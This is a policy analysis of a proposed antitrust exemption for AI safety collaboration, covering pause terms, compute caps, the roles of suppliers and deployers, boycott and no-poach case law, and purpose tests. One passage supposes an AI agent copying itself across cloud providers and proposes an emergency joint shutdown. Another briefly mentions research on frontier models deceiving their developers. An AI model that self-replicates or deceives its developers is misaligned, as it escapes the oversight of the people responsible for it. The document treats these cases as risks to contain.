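The agreement should define the models it covers by their dangerous ability, so that developers can't use it to delay a model without that ability, such as a speech translator. A definition based on size or computing power would be easier to check, but it could include harmless models and miss a small dangerous one. Developers that used such a definition should have to release any covered model that testing showed to lack the dangerous ability.

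Every pause should also have an end date. The length of software tasks that AI can complete by itself has been doubling roughly every four months, according to research by the evaluation organisation METR that Felstead cites. If that continued, 90 days of progress would make the tasks about 1.7 times as long, and a year's would make them eight times as long. A long pause could give safety researchers much more time to catch up, but it would also deprive customers of much more progress. Congress could allow 90 days and let the companies renew the pause if a new test showed that the danger remained. It could also cap the total at a year so that companies could not keep renewing a pause indefinitely.

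As with a capability threshold, each developer should be able to resume as soon as an independent tester finds that it has met the release condition. For some dangers, developers may not know what a solution would look like when the pause begins. Congress could let them start the pause without a release condition but require one before they renew it. After 90 days of research, they should at least be able to say what evidence would persuade them to resume.

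Freedom to leave is the most difficult requirement because it weakens genuine pauses as well as cartels. Cartels often collapse when a member decides that it can earn more by breaking the agreement, and customers benefit. A pause can collapse in the same way. If Cedar leaves with 14 days' notice, Ash and Birch may decide to release their dangerous models on the same day. But the notice would also stop Cedar from gaining a surprise lead, which would make leaving less attractive. The developers could still inspect each other and publicly criticise a company that left, but they could not fine it or cut off its access to their models.

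Some dangers may be so serious that no developer should be free to leave a pause. In those cases, Congress should order the pause. The order could bind companies that had refused to join voluntarily, and developers would not need an antitrust exemption to obey it.

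## Should compute limits, chipmakers, cloud providers and deployers be included?

An exemption can safely let chipmakers and cloud providers help verify a compute limit, but it shouldn't let them agree to stop supplying developers who refuse one. The Collaboration Act doesn't distinguish between these roles. Any company, including a deployer, can use either of its tracks. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI model, such as a hospital with an AI receptionist.

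### Limiting an input

A compute limit restricts an input, something a company needs to make its product. If the bakers in a town agree to use only one oven each, they will probably bake less bread. Agreements on inputs can also hurt suppliers. In 1961, when durum wheat was scarce, American pasta makers agreed to use a blend that was only half durum. A federal appeals court condemned this as price-fixing in *National Macaroni Manufacturers Association v. FTC* (1965), because the makers had acted together to hold down the price of durum. If AI developers agreed to use fewer chips, both their customers and a chipmaker might sue them.

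The main attraction of a compute limit is that outsiders can check it. Researchers measure compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that the chips perform. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calculates it like this:

compute = peak operations per second × share of the peak actually used × seconds in use × number of chips

Suppose 30,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, run at 40% of that speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Together they perform about 10²⁶ operations. An auditor can compare these numbers with the data centre's logs and bills.

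A limit on perplexity is easier to cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never used the letter Z would presumably look weak at predicting ordinary text, but could surely still be extremely capable.

But compute is a weaker measure of danger than a good capability test. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz thinks that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently rather than using more of it. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic disclosed in December that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ operations. Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that a US executive order, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, used the same number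 to identify the largest training runs. A limit set at that number would not have restricted most of Anthropic's recent models.

### Equal and proportional caps

Suppose a developer called Oak has a million AI chips and a smaller one called Fern has 100,000. Each uses all its chips to develop new models. The table compares three limits they might agree on.

| Rule | Oak's chips for development | Fern's chips for development | How Fern can grow |
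|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | By buying more chips |
| Equal cap of 200,000 chips | 200,000 | 100,000 | By doubling, and then not at all |
| Proportional cap of half of today's chips | 500,000 | 50,000 | Not until the cap changes |
| 15% of whatever each company has | 150,000 | 15,000 | By 15,000 for every 100,000 chips it buys |

Under the equal cap, Oak loses 80% of its capacity and Fern can catch up, so Oak would probably refuse to sign. Both might accept the proportional cap, because neither loses its place. Cartels have often based quotas on past sales for the same reason. But keeping the companies in place is bad for customers, because Oak keeps ten times as many chips as Fern even if Fern has better ideas and investors willing to pay for more. A start-up that opens next year would do worst of all, because it has no chips now and its cap would be zero.

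Larsen and Dean propose something like the last rule in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In their illustration of a slowdown, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% to 19% of its compute and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. Customers might therefore pay less for today's models but wait longer for better ones.

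This rule freezes the market less than a cap based on today's chips, since Fern can still expand. But Fern has to find another use for the other 85% of its chips. That is easier for OpenAI and Google, which have hundreds of millions of users to serve, than for a start-up that is still mostly doing research and may have hardly any.

Congress could protect competition better by exempting a compute limit from antitrust law only if the limit left developers below a certain size free to grow. AI regulations often make similar allowances. Dario Amodei told Fortune (2026) that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a certain amount.

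### Who is a "non-Federal entity"?

The definition that the Collaboration Act borrows from the 2015 cyber sharing law sets no minimum or maximum size and doesn't mention any industry. The table applies the definition, as worded in the U.S. Code, to particular parties.

| Party | Can it claim the exemption? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Microsoft or a small cloud company | Yes | Each is a corporation |
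| A bank or hospital that uses AI | Yes | The term includes commercial and nonprofit bodies |
| An engineer at OpenAI | Yes | The term includes persons and employees |
| A state agency or city council | Yes | The term includes state and local governments |
| A federal testing institute | No | It belongs to the federal government |
| The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC | Probably | It is foreign, but not obviously a "foreign power" |
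| The Chinese army | No | It is part of a foreign government |

The definition excludes foreign powers but not foreign companies in general. Under a separate section of the U.S. Code, a company is a foreign power if a foreign government directs and controls it. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, could use the exemption. A private Chinese AI lab could too, unless somebody showed that the Chinese government directed and controlled it.

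The U.S. Senate bill treats a company as a potential adversary if China owns, controls or directs it, so a lab that is 60% owned by a Chinese state fund would count as one even if the fund left its managers alone. American developers could use the exemption to cooperate against the lab, and the lab could claim the same exemption for an agreement of its own. The lab would still have to prove a safety purpose, but the sponsors could prevent this by excluding every company that the bill treats as a potential adversary.

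The sponsors have mostly described the exemption as being for developers. The Office of Representative George Whitesides said it would help "AI labs and security researchers" and let them coordinate with "other model developers". But the text has always been broader, since Latta's June amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives also used the term "non-Federal entities". The U.S. Senate sponsors' one-page summary lists among its endorsers the Health Information Sharing and Analysis Center, whose members mostly use AI rather than develop it.

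It would be better to limit what each type of company may do than to narrow the definition with a minimum size. A minimum size would deny small companies a protection, unlike size thresholds that spare them a legal duty. Just Security argues that start-ups have even fewer ways to cooperate on security than large developers, because they can less easily afford legal review.

### What suppliers can see

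One argument for including suppliers is that a developer that had promised to use less compute could cheat most easily by using chips that nobody was monitoring. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit on the inputs to AI research therefore needs audited accounts of each company's compute, including limits that don't mention compute, such as a delay before a developer uses a new model internally.

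Companies can produce some of this information by themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute. In the technical supplements to the 15% proposal, Dean and Larsen estimate that strong auditing could keep errors to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%.

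Cloud providers could help an auditor find compute that a developer leaves out of its reports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that they add up the compute they provide to each customer, to check compliance with possible export restrictions. It warns that customers could evade this check by splitting their work among providers, so the providers would probably need to share information. For example, a developer might use 4 × 10²⁵ operations at each of three providers. Its total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ would exceed a limit of 10²⁶, but each provider would see only a third of it.

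*Beyond Training* (2026) describes earlier research on how compute providers could protect a model's weights, record who trained what and cut off customers who break the rules, as well as verify developers' claims. It also describes Egan and Heim's proposal that the US government require cloud providers to check the identity of customers doing advanced AI development, as banks do to prevent money laundering.

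Suppliers may see less of how AI is trained and used in future. Rahman writes that new methods make it more feasible to train large models on scattered chips instead of in one conspicuous data centre. People can also run open-weight models without a large cloud provider, and *Beyond Training* reports that one researcher therefore calls control through compute partly obsolete. Checking how people use a finished model also invades their privacy more than checking a training run, because the checker may have to read their questions.

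Outside evaluators could do part of the job instead. Amodei wants evaluators inside AI companies and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. An evaluator at Oak's offices would understand Oak's research much better than a cloud provider would. But if Oak rented 50,000 chips under another name, the cloud provider that supplied them would be more likely to notice.

### The power to shut a rival out

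A few suppliers can decide who gets to build advanced AI. Felstead notes that TSMC has a near monopoly on advanced chips, that ASML has an even stronger one on the machines needed to make them, and that the Justice Department is reportedly investigating Nvidia. A developer that lost access to TSMC's chips might have no good alternative.

The three largest cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also have their own interests in AI. All three build models as well as renting out computers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. A supplier with a financial stake in one developer has a reason to be strict with the others. Chip suppliers have similar ties. Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026) reported that the chip company Broadcom had joined a group seeking about $35 billion to provide Anthropic with more than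 a gigawatt of computing capacity.

Suppose Amazon, Google and Microsoft agree not to rent more than 5,000 chips to a start-up called Moss until it passes a biological safety test. The Collaboration Act's information track wouldn't protect them, because it excludes boycotts and withholding chips isn't "assistance", which the track does cover. Assistance includes hardware, so a cloud provider could lend Moss chips to run the test.

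The delay track probably covers the refusal to supply Moss, because Moss can't train much with 5,000 chips and the track isn't limited to the participants' own AI. The cloud providers might be able to prove their safety purpose if Moss's models were dangerous. They would have to notify the Justice Department beforehand, but they wouldn't have to notify Moss.

Moss could reply that courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly, and that Congress would have used plainer words if it had meant to permit a boycott. The sponsors' summary might support this argument a little, because it lists boycotts as unprotected, but the bill itself excludes them only from the information track.

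Even a supplier that only verifies a compute limit learns valuable secrets. If Moss books 40,000 chips for May and June, Google's cloud staff can guess that Moss is training a large model and will probably release it later in the year.

### How courts treat boycotts

In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), the leading case on group boycotts, a small San Francisco appliance shop sued a department store chain that had a branch next door. Klor's alleged that Broadway-Hale had got manufacturers and distributors of brands such as General Electric and RCA to agree not to supply the shop, or to do so only on worse terms. The defendants pointed out that hundreds of other shops nearby sold the same appliances. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead, holding that the law doesn't tolerate a boycott merely because the victim is one small merchant whose failure would hardly affect the economy.

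The Court later became more willing to consider a boycotter's reasons. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) involved a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers, which expelled a member without a hearing. The former member could still buy from the cooperative but lost its share of the profits. The Court said the rule of reason should apply unless the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something rivals needed to compete. In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), it also limited the per se rule against boycotts to agreements among direct competitors.

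Under these decisions, a court would have little objection if ten small start-ups that shared a data centre expelled a member for ignoring security rules, since the expelled firm could rent chips elsewhere. The agreement against Moss is legally much riskier because it involves three direct competitors that together control much of what Moss needs. Amazon could still turn Moss away on its own.

A company at one level of an industry can also organise a boycott among competitors at another level without those competitors meeting. In the early 1990s Toys "R" Us, which sold about 20% of the toys in the United States, was losing business to warehouse clubs with lower prices. It asked toy makers to stop selling the clubs the same products it carried. Each maker was reluctant to give up those sales unless its rivals did too, so Toys "R" Us passed assurances between them. Mattel's sales to the clubs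 fell from more than $23 million in 1991 to $7.5 million in 1993. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's finding that the retailer had organised an agreement among the toy makers.

The cinema chain in *Interstate Circuit* needed only a letter naming all the distributors to coordinate them. A chipmaker could coordinate cloud providers in the same way. Suppose Nvidia tells five of them that it favours a limit of 10,000 chips for any customer without a safety certificate, and that each will adopt the limit if the other four do. If all five then adopt it, a court could find an agreement among them even if they never spoke to each other. Nvidia might want to improve safety, or it might want to please its largest customers, who all have certificates.

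### Lists, contracts and refusals by deployers

Deployers have less power than chipmakers and cloud providers over who can build AI, but they see more of how people use it. Suppose a software company's AI assistant receives repeated requests from one account for help making nerve gas. The company closes the account and warns other deployers. A shared blocklist is safest when, as here, each deployer decides for itself what to do.

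Two Supreme Court decisions show when such a list can be illegal. In *Eastern States Retail Lumber Dealers' Association v. United States* (1914), timber retailers circulated the names of wholesalers who sold directly to consumers. The retailers had not explicitly agreed to avoid those wholesalers, but the Court inferred a conspiracy because the list had no other real purpose. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), cement makers exchanged information about building contractors who ordered more cement than their contracts entitled them to. The Court allowed this because the makers were protecting themselves from fraud and each still made its own decisions.

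A list of suspected weapon-makers resembles the cement makers' list, while a list of customers who resell AI services cheaply resembles the timber retailers' list. If 1% of the names on a well-meant list of 10,000 are wrong, 100 innocent people or companies could lose access to every major AI service. A statute should therefore require each entry to give a reason, expire after a fixed period and be open to correction. As with the bill's distillation example, the information track would no longer cover the deployers if they agreed with each other to block everyone on the list.

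Deployers might also want common contract terms. For example, 30 hospital groups could draft a clause that requires AI suppliers to report any serious failure within 24 hours. A model clause that each hospital may use or ignore is fairly harmless. In *Paramount Famous Lasky Corporation v. United States* (1930), however, the Supreme Court condemned film distributors for agreeing to deal with cinemas only on a standard contract that required arbitration. The Court accepted that arbitration could be useful, but the distributors had left cinemas with no other terms. If the hospitals all refused to buy without the clause, they would put AI suppliers in much the same position. Their refusal would be even harder to defend if the clause also demanded a 10% discount.

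The last possibility is that deployers jointly refuse to use a model they consider unsafe. The delay track covers this more naturally than it covers a refusal to supply chips, because the hospitals would be limiting their own "use" of AI. The track would cover the risk of a model guiding strangers through making a virus, but probably not the risk of one occasionally recommending the wrong dose.

Such a refusal can put strong pressure on a developer to fix its model, but deployers can often apply that pressure without an agreement. If the hospitals publish the test results, most will probably avoid the model for their own reasons, and one that needs it for a harmless task can still buy it. The argument for acting together is stronger when the model endangers outsiders, because a hospital that stops using a cheap but easily stolen model bears the cost while everyone else benefits.

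A boycott may also protect sellers from competition rather than protect the public. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dressmakers refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held the boycott illegal even if the copying was also wrong. Suppose American software companies with stakes in Anthropic agreed not to use Moonshot's Kimi K3, the suspected copy of Anthropic's Fable. They could say the model lacked safeguards, but they would also be protecting Anthropic from a cheaper competitor.

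### Drawing the line by activity

Congress could include only developers, include suppliers for verification, or include suppliers for everything the exemption covers.

| Boundary | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Developers only | Suppliers cannot use the exemption to exclude anyone | Developers can more easily hide compute |
| Suppliers for verification only | Auditors can check developers' claims | Nobody can force an unwilling developer to comply |
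| Suppliers for all covered conduct | Suppliers can stop a dangerous developer quickly | They can also stop a competitor |

A rule that covered only developers would still include some suppliers, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft are both suppliers and developers. Congress would have to say what a company may do in each role. For example, it could let Google agree to limit its own training but bar it from using its cloud business to impose that limit on Moss.

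The best of these options is probably to include suppliers for verification only. Cloud providers could send each customer's total compute to an independent auditor, which would add up the totals and tell the other participants only whether a developer had kept its promise. The providers' own model-building staff would not see the data. A developer could authorise these reports when it agreed to the compute limit. Suppliers could also pass on warnings about stolen models or suspicious customers. Deployers could also exchange warnings and test results, as long as each decided for itself whom to serve and which models to use.

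This would mean nobody could force Moss to accept a limit. If Moss's work were dangerous enough to justify cutting off its chips, the government should make that decision, based on evidence that Moss could challenge in court. Amazon, Google and Microsoft should not make that decision together, because they have too much to gain if Moss fails.

Emergencies need an exception. If criminals steal a model and run copies of it at three cloud providers, or an AI agent copies itself across them, the providers may have to shut down every copy within minutes, before any can be moved elsewhere. Congress could exempt a joint shutdown for 72 hours if the providers had good reason to believe the model was stolen or out of control. They would have to tell the government immediately and restore service to any customer they cut off by mistake.

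## Should hiring limits attached to joint safety work be covered?

An AI safety exemption should leave out company-wide hiring bans and agreements on pay, because joint safety work doesn't need them. A promise not to recruit the researchers another company has lent is a harder case. Courts would probably already allow it, but the Collaboration Act leaves its status unclear.

Hiring limits come up because the "assistance" that the U.S. Senate bill protects includes lending staff. Safety researchers are expensive and hard to replace, and after a few months working with a competitor's staff, they may prefer to stay there. The law firm Vinson & Elkins notes that employers often defend hiring restrictions by arguing that companies would otherwise be reluctant to introduce their key employees to each other.

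The bill's information track protects companies that "provide or exchange" assistance. That covers lending a researcher, but it doesn't clearly cover a promise about who may recruit that researcher. The track's list of excluded acts doesn't mention wages or hiring. A court might still treat them as excluded, since wages are the price of labour, a hiring ban divides up workers much as a cartel divides up customers, and a salary is a cost. But companies could argue otherwise.

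The delay track has no exclusions. Suppose two developers agree that neither will hire more researchers to make models more capable until both can control the models they already have. This agreement limits "development", as the delay track allows, but it also keeps the developers from bidding against each other for some of the best-paid people in the industry. If sued, they would have to prove that saving money was no more than an insubstantial part of their purpose.

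### The Silicon Valley cases

In a no-poach agreement, employers agree not to recruit or hire each other's staff. In the 2000s several technology companies agreed not to "cold call" each other's employees, which meant not approaching people who had not applied for a job. When a Google recruiter contacted an Apple engineer in 2007, Steve Jobs complained to Google's chief executive, and Google told Apple that it would dismiss the recruiter within the hour.

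In September 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over hiring limits they had agreed to, and it sued Lucasfilm that December. Some of these companies did work together, but the department objected that the limits covered all employees, including those with no connection to a joint project. The companies settled without paying fines.

The 2010 settlement still allowed a promise not to recruit if it was reasonably necessary to a legitimate collaboration. A written promise had to identify the project, cover only employees the companies expected to be directly involved, and end on a stated date or event. A developer that lends researchers could work within those terms.

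The employees then brought a class action. Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar settled for $20 million. The other four companies offered $324.5 million, which the judge rejected as too low, and later paid $415 million. The settlements totaled $435 million, or about $6,800 for each of roughly 64,000 workers before legal fees. Cleary Gottlieb's *Antitrust Agencies Issue Revised Labor Guidance in Waning Days of Biden Administration* gives the same total. Because the companies settled, no court issued a final ruling on whether their agreements were illegal.

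### Nurses and hamburgers

Courts call a hiring limit "naked" if it only suppresses competition and "ancillary" if it supports a real joint project. Two appeals courts have recently explained how to tell the difference.

AMN, an agency that supplies travelling nurses to hospitals, had more requests than it could fill. It passed some to a smaller agency, Aya, which promised not to solicit AMN's employees. In 2015 Aya began recruiting them anyway, AMN ended the relationship, and Aya sued. In *Aya Healthcare Services v. AMN Healthcare* (2021), Judge Milan Smith held that the promise was ancillary, meaning that it was subordinate to a legitimate collaboration and reasonably necessary to it. The collaboration supplied hospitals with more nurses, and without the promise AMN would have been less willing to share work, since Aya might take its staff.

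Aya's strongest objection was that the promise had no end date. Smith replied that a court should ask whether the restraint promoted the joint work when the companies adopted it, rather than what remained after the work ended. At this stage, AMN also didn't have to show that no milder promise would have worked. The court then applied the rule of reason, and Aya lost because it couldn't show that the promise had harmed competition.

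McDonald's had a much broader rule. Each franchise operator promised not to hire anyone who worked for McDonald's or another franchise until six months after they had left. Leinani Deslandes, who said the rule had kept her from a better-paid job at another branch, sued in 2017. The trial judge considered the rule ancillary because it was part of franchise contracts that led to more restaurants.

Judge Frank Easterbrook sent the case back in *Leinani Deslandes v. McDonald's USA LLC* (2023). He wrote that a hiring limit isn't ancillary merely because it appears in a useful contract, and that cheaper food for customers can't excuse lower pay for workers. He accepted that a franchise might need time to recover the cost of training a worker, but said that wouldn't explain why a restaurant in North Dakota couldn't hire someone from North Carolina, or why the ban lasted as long as the job did. A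 concurring judge added that the companies must prove that a restraint is ancillary.

According to the law firm Steptoe, this was the first appellate opinion to conclude that no-poach agreements can be illegal per se. In *Aya*, the court had said only that the government's arguments for that rule had "considerable merit".

An AI researcher might have a better chance than Deslandes of winning under the rule of reason, which requires proof that the employers have market power. Deslandes lived within ten miles of 517 quick-service restaurants. A researcher who studies whether frontier models deceive their developers may have only four or five possible employers with unreleased models to study.

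### Recent enforcement

The US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission warned in their *Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers* (January 2025) that no-poach and wage-fixing agreements can be crimes even if nobody's pay falls. These include agreements not to cold call workers and agreements that set only a range or starting point for pay. A footnote allows for ancillary limits and cites *Aya*. But the agencies also noted that partners in a joint venture can still compete for workers, and may break the law by sharing pay data even when the venture is legitimate.

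The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) complained that the guidelines offer little help in deciding which ancillary agreements are reasonably necessary. The guidelines' authority is also uncertain. The Federal Trade Commission's two Republican members, including Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the commission, voted against them four days before the change of administration. As of January 2026 the agencies had not formally withdrawn the guidelines, according to the law firm WSGR, and Ferguson had set up a task force that prioritizes many of the same practices.

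Prosecutors have had mixed results. In 2022 a jury acquitted the dialysis company DaVita and its former chief executive of no-poach charges. In 2023 a judge acquitted six aerospace managers and executives accused of restricting the hiring of engineers, because the alleged agreement had too many exceptions to meaningfully divide the market. The Justice Department won its first jury conviction in a labour case in April 2025, against Eduardo Lopez, who had run a home nursing business in Las Vegas. He had agreed with competitors to hold down nurses' wages and had written of a "mutual agreement" to "stay within the same hourly rate". WSGR reports a sentence of 40 months in custody and a $550,000 fine.

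New guidance on cooperation between competitors might settle some of this. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance* (2026) listed "labor collaborations" among the subjects the guidance might cover. The agencies stopped taking comments on 21 May, according to Ward & Berry's *DOJ and FTC Signal New Direction on Competitor Collaborations* (2026).

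American developers would also have to consider European law. In June 2025 the European Commission fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for a cartel that included a no-poach agreement. Delivery Hero owned a minority stake in Glovo, which the Commission found had helped the cartel. Any hiring promises between Anthropic and its investors Amazon and Google would therefore need particular care.

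### What happened to young doctors' pay

Congress has exempted a hiring arrangement among competitors from antitrust law before. American medical graduates train for several years as residents in teaching hospitals. Students and hospitals rank each other, and a computer program called the Match assigns each successful student to one hospital. Before the Match began in the early 1950s, hospitals pressed students to accept offers long before they were ready to choose.

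In 2002 medical residents sued the organisations and hospitals behind the Match, alleging that the Match, combined with accreditation rules and pay surveys, held down their wages. A judge let the main claim go ahead in February 2004. Two months later Congress attached an antitrust exemption for the Match to a pensions bill, without holding hearings.

The exemption, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Confirmation of antitrust status of graduate medical resident matching programs* (2024), has three main parts:

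- Running or joining a matching programme doesn't violate antitrust law.
- Nobody may use evidence of doing so to support an antitrust claim in federal court.
- Agreements between two or more residency programmes to fix residents' pay or benefits remain subject to antitrust law.

The residents lost *Jung v. Ass’n of Am. Med. Colls* in the US District Court for the District of Columbia, despite the third part's apparently strong protection for wages. The ban on evidence defeated their claim because they had put the Match at the centre of their complaint and the judge could not separate it from the rest. The court explained that the first part would not have defeated the claim, since lawful acts can still form part of an unlawful conspiracy. The judge also read the protection for wages narrowly, as covering only agreements among the residency programmes, whereas the residents had accused outside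 organisations too.

Critics say the Match has kept pay low. *Medical Mis-Match* (2026), a report by the House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff, found that first-year residents earned $66,712 on average in 2024, less than in 1971 after inflation. Their pay also varies little. A first-year resident at the 75th percentile earns only $9,000 more than one at the 25th, while the same gap among nurse practitioners is more than $39,000. More than 95% of hospitals pay all their new residents the same, whatever their specialty.

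These figures don't prove that the Match is responsible. It was already running in 1971, so it can't by itself explain why pay has fallen since. The report also cites a 2006 study that used a theoretical model to show how a match with fixed salaries can lower and compress wages. Evidence from actual pay is less clear. In 2003 the economists Muriel Niederle and Alvin Roth compared medical fellowships that used a match with others that didn't, and found no significant difference in pay. Roth was not a neutral observer, because he had helped redesign the Match.

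Congress is now reconsidering the exemption. Some witnesses at a hearing in May 2025 warned that ending the current system would cause disorder, according to Perleoni's *House Judiciary Subcommittee Reviews Medical Residency Match Antitrust Exemption*. Perleoni works for the Association of American Medical Colleges, one of the organisations the residents sued. A bill described in the Office of Senator Lee's *Lee Introduces Restoring Rights of Medical Residents Act* would repeal the exemption but leave the Match in place.

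The lawsuit shows that a ban on wage-fixing does little to protect workers if they can't use the evidence they need to prove a violation, whether or not the Match affected wages. The Collaboration Act doesn't restrict evidence, and its sponsors should resist any request to add a rule that does. If two developers used a joint safety team to compare salaries, their researchers would need to tell the court about the team to prove wage-fixing.

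### Twelve researchers for six months

Suppose that from March to August, a developer called Alder lends twelve safety researchers to a joint evaluation with Linden, a competitor. Alder employs 300 safety staff and Linden employs 200. The companies consider three terms.

| Term | Ordinary antitrust law | The Collaboration Act |
|---|---|---|
| Linden won't solicit the twelve before September | Probably lawful, as an ancillary restraint | Unclear, because the bill mentions personnel but not recruitment |
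| Neither company will hire the other's safety staff | Probably illegal per se | Probably not protected |
| Both will use one pay scale for safety researchers | Illegal per se, and possibly a crime | Almost certainly not protected |

The narrow promise closely resembles the one in *Aya*. Without it, Alder might send its twelve most replaceable people instead of its best. Alder couldn't use the training argument from the McDonald's case, since the researchers were experts before they arrived, but it could argue that it would not lend them at all without the promise. The promise also leaves each of the twelve free to apply to Linden on their own initiative.

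The company-wide ban covers 500 people, 488 of whom have no part in the evaluation. If one in ten of the 500 would otherwise have moved for an extra $100,000 a year, the ban would cost them $5 million a year, or $15 million in trebled damages. On the same assumptions, the narrow promise would cost the twelve about $60,000 altogether. The ban would also hurt people who never meant to leave, because an outside offer is often the quickest way to get a raise.

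Alder and Linden might want a shared pay scale because someone earning $400,000 could resent a colleague at the next desk who earns $550,000 for the same work. That is a management problem rather than a safety problem. Each company can keep paying its own staff, and Linden can pay Alder a flat fee for the loaned staff so that it never sees their salaries.

State law can also make hiring limits unenforceable. In *VL Systems v. Unisen* (2007), a California appeals court refused to enforce a consulting firm's contract that barred a client from hiring any of the firm's employees, including those who had never worked for that client. The court suggested that a narrower ban on soliciting employees who had worked for the client might be acceptable. It relied on a California statute that protects people's freedom to change jobs, so a federal antitrust exemption might not override the ruling.

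### Cover, exclude or stay silent?

The main reason to exempt the narrow promise is legal certainty. Deslandes sued in 2017, and six years later the courts still hadn't decided whether the McDonald's rule was ancillary. A developer's lawyers may not want to risk a similar dispute over a six-month evaluation. Since the bill's sponsors evidently want companies to lend each other staff, they could reasonably protect a modest promise that makes lending easier.

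The case for excluding every labour term is that these terms would hurt workers, who had no part in the agreement. Companies also tend to seek broader limits than they need, as McDonald's did when it applied a hiring ban to the whole country. And an exclusion would not make the narrow promise illegal, because Alder and Linden could still defend it under ordinary antitrust law and would have a good chance of winning.

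Congress could also leave hiring to ordinary law by saying nothing, as the bill does now. Courts already have workable tests, and they can consider facts that a statute can't anticipate, such as how many other employers could hire a researcher. But companies could then argue that a hiring limit is part of the "assistance" the bill protects. The evaluation itself could also lose protection, because Alder wants the promise partly to keep valuable employees, which is a commercial purpose. A court that treated the loan and the promise as one action might deny protection to both, as it might with a price freeze added to a pause.

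The best solution is probably to exclude agreements on pay and hiring from both tracks, but to give the narrow promise the same protection from the per se rule and treble damages that joint research already has. To qualify, the companies would have to name the researchers in writing, tell them about the promise, and end it when the loan ends. The bill should also state that the joint evaluation keeps its exemption if the promise meets these conditions. This would give Alder most of the certainty it needs, while letting a researcher sue if the promise did real harm.

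### Researchers who leave over safety

Hiring limits can also make AI less safe by trapping people who object to what their employer is doing. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety research, saying safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic later that month. A company-wide hiring ban between the two would have prevented the move. It would also have weakened the pressure Amodei describes on companies to copy more responsible rivals.

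Suppose one of the twelve decides in June that Alder is about to release a dangerous model. Under the narrow promise, the researcher can resign and apply to Linden, but Linden's managers might not reply for fear of breaking the contract. The promise should state that answering an application, or advertising a job to the public, isn't solicitation. It could also lapse for anybody who has formally raised a safety concern. A few people might invent a concern to get a better job, but Alder would lose little, since the promise ends in August.

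Confidentiality rules can have the same effect as a hiring ban. The twelve will learn secrets about Linden's models as well as Alder's, and both companies can fairly forbid them to share those secrets. But the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission warn that a non-disclosure agreement may be illegal if it is so broad that a worker can't take another job in the industry. Such an agreement can also violate federal law if its wording suggests that an employee could be sued for reporting a possible crime to the government.

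Federal law protects employees from retaliation for reporting antitrust crimes, including wage-fixing and no-poach agreements. That would help a researcher who reported a secret hiring ban, but not one who reported only that a model had failed a safety test. Congress could close this gap for joint projects by denying the exemption to any company that punishes a participant for reporting a covered risk to the government.

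## Should protection depend on purpose, necessity or the least restrictive means?

Protection for an exchange of information should depend mainly on its purpose, while protection for an agreement to hold back a model should depend mainly on whether safety reasonably requires it. The Collaboration Act relies on purpose for both. A company could therefore lose protection for a sensible delay because it also hoped to make money, or keep protection for a wasteful one because its intentions were good.

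### Six possible conditions

Suppose a town's bakers agree to stop selling rye bread for two weeks because a poisonous fungus has got into the flour. A statute could impose any of six conditions on them.

| Condition | What the bakers would have to prove | Evidence that could prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Good faith | They honestly believed the flour was dangerous | A doctor's warning that they read before they agreed |
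| Primary purpose | Protecting customers was their main reason | Minutes showing that they expected to lose money and agreed anyway |
| Exclusive purpose | They had no other reason of any substance | No sign that they also wanted to sell off old white bread |
| Reasonable necessity | Customers needed roughly this much protection, and the bakers had to act together to provide it | A laboratory's estimate that testing the flour would take 12 days |
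| Proportionality | The protection was worth more than the bread customers went without | The number of likely poisonings, set against the shortage and higher prices |
| Least restrictive means | No milder agreement would have protected customers as well | Proof that they couldn't simply have withdrawn the loaves made with one mill's flour |

A baker who proves that safety was the exclusive purpose of an agreement has also proved that it was the primary one, and an agreement that is the least restrictive means is also reasonably necessary. Proportionality is a separate test. If the fungus gave one customer in a million a mild stomach ache, a total withdrawal might be the only way to prevent it and still be disproportionate.

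AI developers would prove an agreement's purpose with board minutes, messages between executives and revenue forecasts. They would prove necessity with test results, estimates of how long a repair takes, and reasons why one company couldn't solve the problem alone. An outside expert can check most of the evidence on necessity, but the evidence on purpose comes largely from the companies' own files, written by people who will know that a court may read them.

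### "Not more than an insubstantial part"

Under the U.S. Senate bill, an action has an exclusive purpose if "not more than an insubstantial part" of it is for other purposes. The bill doesn't specify how much is insubstantial. Courts might look to tax law, because a U.S. tax regulation has almost the same wording in its test for whether a charity operates exclusively for charitable purposes.

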